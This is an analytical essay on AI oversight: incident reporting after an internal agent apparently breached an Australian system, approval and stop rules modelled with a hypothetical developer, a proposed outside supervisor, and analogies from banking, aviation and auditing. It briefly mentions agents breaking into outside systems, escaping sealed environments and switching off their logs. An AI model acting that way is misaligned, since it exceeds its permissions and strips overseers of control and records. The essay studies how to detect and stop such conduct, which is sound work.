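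The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and under it developers should make a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the code applies to models on the European market, and this case involved an internal agent in an Australian system. Even in Europe, officials have learned of incidents late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU found out about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

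Australia's rules on data breaches and critical infrastructure require the organisation that holds the data or runs the system to report incidents, but Services Australia could not report an intrusion it hadn't noticed. Nobody seems to have written a rule for a company that discovers, weeks later, that its software has broken in somewhere. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent under ordinary computer crime laws, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the intrusion.

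#### What would have closed the gap

Existing deadlines would have helped only modestly in this case. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 15 days of recording the breach, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought it forward to about 15 August. Either way, the agent's visit would have gone unreported for around two months, because both deadlines start only once the company discovers the breach. Deadlines of this kind may even reward a company for not looking for breaches.

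A duty to monitor would have shortened the longest delay. A law could require developers to record every attempt by an internal agent to reach an outside system, and to check those records within, say, a week. OpenAI's later monitoring is designed to do this in minutes, so the burden seems manageable for a large developer. The rule would need to cover training and testing, since an internal agent caused this breach.

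As with reports to a board, a plain event should trigger a report to government, in this case access to someone else's system without permission. Under OpenAI's framework, the company investigates an incident, then analyses whether it meets the legal criteria for a report. Whether an agent entered a server is easier to establish than a test that depends on "materially increased catastrophic risk", which lets lawyers argue for weeks over facts that only the company has.

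The developer should also have to tell both the affected organisation and a named national contact on duty at all hours. Part of OpenAI's delay is defensible, because its security team had to find one event among billions of runs and confirm it was real. Researchers often take weeks to report a flaw in someone else's software, but OpenAI was responsible for the agent that had exploited this one, and it could have sent a two-line warning while it checked the details.

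The Australian government expects to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. It could fine an American developer that sells in Australia, but it would still depend on that developer, or on a government with access to the developer, to discover the next breach.

### When a law enforces a company's own promises

Regulators who know less than developers have a reason to let developers write the rules, as SB 53 does. Larkfield publishes its own standard for how often a model's log may fail, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't keep to it. Executives could once have quietly dropped such a commitment, but it is now a legal duty. The state also avoids writing technical rules that would be out of date within a year, and courts have a definite standard to apply.

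It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to ask for weaker promises. If Larkfield promises that "agents' logs will be complete", one missing entry is evidence of a violation. If it promises only to "maintain logging where appropriate", hardly anything is evidence of one. A careful company that made the first promise could therefore be penalized for a fault that a company with the vaguer promise could ignore.

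OpenAI's case is some evidence of this. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards promised in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI denied it and said the wording of the promise was ambiguous. In May, OpenAI designated the new *Frontier Governance Framework*, which promises less about decisions, as its framework under SB 53. The complaint may have had nothing to do with the change. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework, in December 2025, so lawyers may simply advise companies to do this once a voluntary policy has legal consequences.

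Neither company abandoned its more ambitious policy, which is a point in the law's favour. A developer that publishes a vague framework also risks unfavourable comparisons by rivals, customers and journalists. And SB 53 limits how far a developer can weaken its commitments. The framework must address every subject on the state's list, and the developer must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI might therefore break the law if it falsely told the public that it followed the *Preparedness Framework*, even though that document is not its official framework.

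The European approach is less exposed to this problem. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever they have promised, so a company that weakened its framework would still have the same legal duty. Following the code is only one way to meet it. But a developer can't know in advance exactly what the Commission will consider enough, and the Commission needs its own experts to judge. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, so it may often have to rely on the company's view.

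A state could combine the two by requiring a few promises by law and enforcing any others a company makes. The required promises might include keeping complete records of what internal agents do and naming a person who can stop a run. A company that broke one of its additional promises could face a lower penalty, or none the first time, if it promptly reported and repaired the failure. Larkfield would then lose less by promising complete logs, and the state would hear about the one session in 200 from the company itself.

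## How several approvals and stop powers work together

Before releasing a new model, a large developer may need the consent of a safety group, the chief executive and a board committee, while an outside auditor and a regulator observe. How much adding another reviewer reduces the chance of a dangerous release depends largely on where that reviewer gets their information.

### The arithmetic of approval

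In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) compared organisations whose members share a goal but make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one member's approval is enough. A committee can require any number of approvals in between. Requiring more approvals lets through fewer bad projects but blocks more good ones.

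Suppose Larkfield has three reviewers. Each approves a safe release with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three approve is 0.9³ = 0.729 for a safe release and 0.3³ = 0.027 for an unsafe one.

| Approvals needed | Safe releases that pass | Unsafe releases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 21.6% |
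| All three | 72.9% | 2.7% |

The number of approvals Larkfield should require depends on the stakes. Suppose one proposed release in ten is unsafe. Requiring all three approvals is then better than requiring two if an unsafe release does more than about 12 times as much harm as a safe one does good. If it does more than 243 times as much, even three approvals are not enough, and Larkfield should release nothing until it has better reviewers. A majority vote might therefore suit a small update to a chatbot, but not a model that can break into computer systems.

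Reviewing in sequence saves work, because nobody examines a release that an earlier reviewer has rejected. An unsafe release would need 1.4 reviews on average instead of three. But a release that passes has to wait for three reviews in a row, and Sah and Stiglitz note that competitors may act in the meantime. A developer racing competitors may prefer simultaneous reviews despite the extra work.

All these figures change if the reviewers rely on the same briefing. Suppose the chief executive's staff write it, and in 20% of unsafe cases it hides the flaw so well that everyone approves. The share of unsafe releases that all three reviewers approve is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or 22.2%, about eight times as high as before. If one reviewer has independent evidence and approves only 30% of the releases whose flaw the briefing hides, the share falls to 8.2%.

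Misled reviewers might not always approve the release. If each approved it with probability 0.9, as they would a safe one, the two figures would be 16.7% and 7.0%, so independent evidence would still more than halve the risk.

A fourth reviewer who reads the same briefing would hardly help. The share of unsafe releases that pass would fall only from 22.2% to 20.6%, and no number of such reviewers could bring it below 20%. The share of safe releases that pass would also drop, from 72.9% to 65.6%. Larkfield would do much better to let one of its existing reviewers search the model's logs, which would block no additional safe releases.

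*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, an earlier paper by Sah and Stiglitz (1986), also treats who gathers information, and who passes what to whom, as part of an organisation's design. In their 1988 model, reviewers tell one another only "yes" or "no". Real reviewers can explain their objections, which may alert colleagues to a flaw they missed, but a confident reviewer can also talk a colleague out of a correct doubt. One way to get the benefit of discussion with less of this risk is for each reviewer to write down an opinion before the meeting.

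### When extra checkers make each other less careful

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises his three reasons. A single fault can defeat every supposedly separate safeguard, as the shared briefing does at Larkfield. People check less thoroughly when they know that others will check too. People also take more risks when they feel safer, so an engineer who trusts the reviewers may submit work without testing it again.

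Adding a third reviewer helps unless the reviewers become considerably less careful. Two careful reviewers at Larkfield, who each approve 30% of unsafe releases, would together pass 9% of them. Three reviewers would do worse than that only if each approved more than about 45%. If each approved 67%, the three together would be no better than one careful reviewer.

Nobody has good figures for how much less careful people become when others share the job. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, found that Sagan's result depended heavily on how each added guard was assumed to affect the others. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If the guards otherwise act independently, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new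 guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that.

*How a System Backfires*, by Ghaffarzadegan, uses a computer simulation to explore Sagan's ideas. In the simulation, faults that affected all the guards could make security worse, and when guards reduced their effort, guards were wasted and those faults became more harmful. The simulation takes its mechanisms from Sagan, so it can't establish how strong they are in practice. Norman's example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft is also ambiguous. The craft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the mistake, but the reviewers may equally have relied on the same faulty information.

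Bunn suggested using data from mock attacks, which nuclear sites already carried out. A developer could similarly plant a known fault in the evidence for a practice release and see who finds it. It could also give each reviewer a different question, so that nobody can assume a colleague has answered it.

### Who may stop, and who may restart

Approval rules don't help once an activity is under way. Lawmakers have proposed "kill switches" for AI, but Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

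If any one of Larkfield's three reviewers can halt a training run, they will halt 97.3% of unsafe runs and 27.1% of safe ones. Requiring all three to agree would stop almost no safe runs, but only 34.3% of unsafe ones. Letting one person stop a run alone is therefore more attractive when a halt is short and does little harm than when it would ruin weeks of work or when the model is protecting a hospital's computers.

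The protection also depends on the rule for restarting. Suppose any reviewer can halt a run, and all three then reassess it from scratch using new evidence. If restarting takes all three votes, 92.7% of safe runs and 5.3% of unsafe ones eventually continue, including those that nobody halted. Requiring only two votes raises those figures to 99.2% and 23.7%, which lets a few more safe runs continue but more than quadruples the number of unsafe ones that do.

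Management might also keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. If all three votes are required and each request is judged afresh, about 24% of unsafe runs would be approved within ten attempts. Larkfield could prevent this by refusing to reconsider a halted run until someone has repaired the fault or produced new evidence. The person who ordered the halt should help decide whether to restart the run but shouldn't decide alone, because they may not want to admit they raised a false alarm.

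### Ties, overrides and deadlines

A tied vote suggests that a release may be unsafe. If four directors judge as Larkfield's reviewers do, they will split two against two on 4.9% of safe releases and 26.5% of unsafe ones. If one release in ten is unsafe, a tie raises the chance that the release under review is unsafe to about 38%. This is a good reason to delay a release when the vote is tied. Many boards let the chair or chief executive break ties, which lets an executive who proposed the release settle doubts about it.

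An override rule can weaken a requirement for unanimous approval without changing its wording. If Larkfield's chief executive may overrule one objector but not two, and always overrules a lone objector, a release needs only two approvals, and 21.6% of unsafe releases will pass instead of 2.7%. But if the company allowed no overrides, one reviewer who misread a graph could block a release. Larkfield could give the override decision to someone who neither proposed the release nor depends on it for a bonus.

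Sharma would require the company to name the person who authorises an override and record their reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later. An unauthorised override should be reported promptly to the responsible board committee and lead to a plan to correct the problem, with clear consequences for whoever ordered it. The recorded reason is useful only if it answers the objection, and "commercial need" doesn't explain why a model that switches off its log is safe.

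Reviewers also need enough time, and there has to be a rule for what happens if they haven't answered when it runs out. Management gains by sending the evidence late if silence counts as approval, but if silence blocks a release, a reviewer can delay it indefinitely without giving a reason. Larkfield could start the review period only when the evidence is complete and let reviewers extend it once for a stated reason. After that, the board would decide, and the release would wait until it did.

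### Who pays for a delay

Sharma proposes a 90-day stress test because the right to order a delay is of little use if the company can't afford one. At Larkfield, where a three-week delay would cost $50 million, a 90-day delay would cost about $214 million at the same daily rate. Sharma doesn't offer 90 days as a universal standard, and the board might choose a different length. But it should learn the cost before the launch, while it can still set money aside or sign more flexible contracts.

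Larkfield should also decide who inside the company bears the cost of a safety delay. If the sales team loses its bonuses because the head of safety ordered a delay, the next warning will be less welcome. The board could adjust sales targets to allow for such delays. Customers could agree to accept later delivery when a safety review requires it. Sharma suggests that companies buying AI should in return negotiate notice of any material change in the protections the developer promised and, where feasible, a right to end the contract.

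### A proposal for an outside supervisor

The proposal in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, combines many of these rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that people control an AI system only if someone can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act.

The researchers want a named person to own every consequential decision. A record made before anyone acts on the decision would show who supplied the evidence, who decided, any challenge, and whether the company could still stop or undo the decision. The outcome would be added later. Each long-running AI agent would need a similar record listing a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. This would help when an employee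 sets an agent to work and then leaves the company.

An outside team with the same access as an employee would supervise each developer and could halt specific actions, such as starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed environment. A concern would go to a senior person at the developer, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Developers would pay into a shared fund that pays the supervisors, so no company could retaliate against a supervisor by withholding pay.

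Each developer would also publish how long it took to build each new model generation and how long an independent team took to check it. The independent body would define the review in advance, so neither the developer nor the team could shrink the task to meet a deadline. The developer would state ahead of time which parts must be complete before its next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the two times as warning signs, but they are more concerned about "review debt", the unresolved findings about one model that a developer carries into the next.

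Comparing build time with review time could mislead, because reviews can fall behind even when a model takes longer to build than to check. Suppose Larkfield takes 300 days to build a model and 150 days to check it. If it builds several at once and finishes one every 110 days, a single review team falls another 40 days behind with each model. The published figures should therefore include the interval between models and the number still waiting for review.

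The plan has three stages:

| Stage | What would happen | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A developer names its decision-makers and publishes its records and review times | One developer |
| Contract | Developers give outside supervisors the power to stop specific actions | Several developers |
| Law | A state requires licences and reports, and penalises breaches | A legislature |

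For now, the researchers ask only for publication, which puts little burden on a developer and need not slow it down. A useful answer would contain a name, a date, a measurable number, and either evidence that someone has used or tested the stop or an admission that nobody has. Publication alone would not have stopped Larkfield's release, but it would have made it hard for the company to claim later that nobody had made the decision.

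The contract needs more work. In the main text, the independent body decides whether to extend an emergency stop and defines what counts as a completed review. But a draft of the body's terms describes five to seven people who judge whether companies' answers are adequate and do not evaluate models or act as a regulator. They would struggle to decide whether an agent's escape justified extending a stop by another month. The draft also caps each contributor at 20% of the funding, so the body would need at least five contributors. Both developers and investors can contribute, but investors in AI companies also lose money when a supervisor orders a delay.

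Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review. They collected fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to nuclear launch keys, which they say illustrate their principles but are not evidence that such arrangements would work for AI.

### Lessons from banking, aviation and accounting

#### Credit Suisse

The proposal's main model is bank supervision. A bank supervisor can start with a question, move to a warning and then an order, and as a last step freeze a product or withdraw a licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never took that last step before the bank collapsed in March 2023.

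FINMA (2023), the bank's supervisor, however, reports that it carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank from 2018 to 2022 and recorded 382 points requiring action, 113 of which it classed as high or critical risks. It imposed extra capital charges, intervened in governance and pay, and restricted some business. It says this exhausted its legal powers.

FINMA has an obvious interest in saying that it did all it could, but both accounts may still be largely right. Closing a bank of that size would probably have caused the crisis FINMA wanted to prevent, so its strongest power was also the hardest to use. In *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA asks for more moderate powers, including fines, regular publication of enforcement cases, and rules that make senior managers personally responsible for particular areas. An AI supervisor might likewise find the power to cut one model's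 internet access more useful than the power to shut down all training.

FINMA's experience with Credit Suisse supports the proposal's emphasis on named people and tested stops. FINMA approved the bank's recovery plans in 2022, but the bank could not carry out some of the measures as planned during the crisis. The case gives less support to published thresholds, because Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and still lost its customers' confidence. A developer could likewise meet every target for its review times and still have misunderstood its model.

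Bank supervision also takes many people. FINMA had a core team of about six for each of Switzerland's two large banks, the same number as METR has at Anthropic. Including specialists, it devoted about 40 full-time positions to the two banks. Its supervisors received internal audit reports and board papers, and in 2021 they met Credit Suisse's chair every month, but they couldn't make the bank's managers fix its problems permanently.

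#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues blame an arrangement in which the American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own aircraft. The regulator had the power to ground the aircraft but used it only after the second crash.

The regulator also lacked important information. In 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives found that Boeing had withheld the results of a simulator test. A pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when flight-control software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. The regulator was like Larkfield's reviewers when the briefing hides a flaw. A stronger power to ground aircraft would not have helped before the first crash unless the regulator had learned of the test or run its own.

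Congress responded by tightening the rules on delegation but did not abolish it. The regulator would have needed far more engineers to check everything itself, and a supervisor of AI developers would face the same shortage. A practical compromise is to let the developer run most tests while the supervisor chooses some of them, repeats a sample and reads the raw results.

#### Enron's auditor

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the case as an example of the danger of letting a company pay the people who check it.

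Enron's fees were a tiny part of Andersen's worldwide income, so the firm could have afforded to lose Enron. They mattered much more to the Houston partners who handled the account. Carl Bass, a specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. In 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off its Enron work. Enron therefore paid for the checks on its accounts and also influenced who carried them out. An overseer of an AI developer would need protection from both kinds of influence.

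The American reforms that followed did not go as far as a shared fund. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors must hire them, and auditors may no longer sell their clients many other services. The reforms also created an oversight board, funded mostly by a levy on listed companies and brokers, to inspect the auditors. AI developers could adopt this model more easily than a shared fund, because each could keep its existing evaluator while an independent body checked the evaluator's work.

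### Objections to an outside stop

The most obvious drawback of requiring another approval is that more safe releases get blocked by mistake. Suppose Larkfield's three reviewers share a briefing, and the company also needs an outside supervisor's approval. If the supervisor has independent evidence and makes the same kinds of mistake as the others, the share of unsafe releases that pass falls from 22.2% to 6.6%. The supervisor also blocks a tenth of the safe releases that would otherwise have passed. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, adding the supervisor is worthwhile when an unsafe release does at least about four times as much harm as a safe one does good.

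A supervisor who knows less than the company is much harder to justify. One who relies on the same briefing as everyone else is justified only if an unsafe release would do at least about 43 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Because a supervisor would depend on the developer for access and expertise, Rosenbacke and colleagues want every limit on access recorded and published. Starting with stops that require little inside knowledge would also help. It is easier for an outsider to measure the computing power of a training run, or to see that an agent has left its sealed environment, than to judge how capable a model is.

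Some false alarms do less harm than these figures suggest, because the developer can release a safe model once the supervisor has checked it. This is true only if the check ends, so the proposed contract would keep emergency stops short, allow a quick appeal and require the supervisor to give written reasons. It would also require a record of the supervisor's decisions not to act, so that a supervisor who never stopped anything would have to explain why.

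Shared funding would reduce the risk of capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the industry it oversees, but the companies might all prefer a lenient supervisor. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. The talks grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a body like the one American brokers fund to regulate themselves. If developers could jointly cut such a body's budget, it would have good reason to be lenient. Committing the money several years ahead would weaken that incentive.

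Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, is funded through a separate trust. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a board member to assess what AI oversight would need. The board's rulings bind Meta only on particular posts, so the company gives up very little by obeying one. An order to stop a training run would be a much harder test of a supervisor's independence.

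Another safeguard is to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. Each developer would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also asks governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have enough money and access. These evaluators would publish reviews but couldn't stop a release.

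Governments can capture a supervisor too. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setters and auditors instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A president could use such a regulator to punish an unfriendly company or spare a favoured one. But independent auditors still need someone to enforce their findings, and a private body has no power over a company that never signed a contract with it.

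Fear of lawsuits or public blame could make a supervisor too timid or too strict. If Larkfield could sue over every mistaken halt, a supervisor might not order one that could bring a $50 million claim. If the public blamed the supervisor for every accident, it might approve almost nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge decision-makers by whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warnings, and not only by the outcome. Many countries legally protect bank supervisors who act in good faith. A contract could give an AI supervisor similar protection against claims by the developers that signed it, but not against claims by injured outsiders.

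The developer must also remain responsible for its own decisions. If executives could defend a harmful release by saying that the supervisor hadn't stopped it, they would have less reason to be careful. The contract should therefore state that a supervisor's silence doesn't count as approval.

The hardest problem for any contractual arrangement is that competitors who haven't signed can carry on. If only one developer let outsiders stop its work, it could lose customers and researchers to a rival that didn't, and the world might be no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues would bring the stops into force only once a set number of developers had signed, much as a treaty takes effect once enough countries ratify it. Insurers, customers and suppliers of computing power could then refuse to deal with companies that stayed out. But they would have to turn away profitable business, and a foreign developer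 with its own chips might not need any of them. Agreements between rivals to delay products could also conflict with competition law.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to an encouraging precedent in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through their clearing house. If people began to doubt a member, the clearing house inspected its business and published the results, and it could suspend or expel a bank that did badly. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments. AI developers have no similar institution that they all need, though a large cloud provider could fill part of that role for some of them.

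A supervisor inside each company could also miss a danger that builds up across several. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) adapts the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, because checking one model at a time doesn't reveal such dangers. Developers would send a government clearinghouse structured reports about the models they use internally, and the clearinghouse would pass the reports to specialists who could prepare defences. Developers would also commit in advance to what they would do if the warnings mounted. If five developers each reported one agent escaping through the same piece of software, the clearinghouse could warn a sixth before it happened there.
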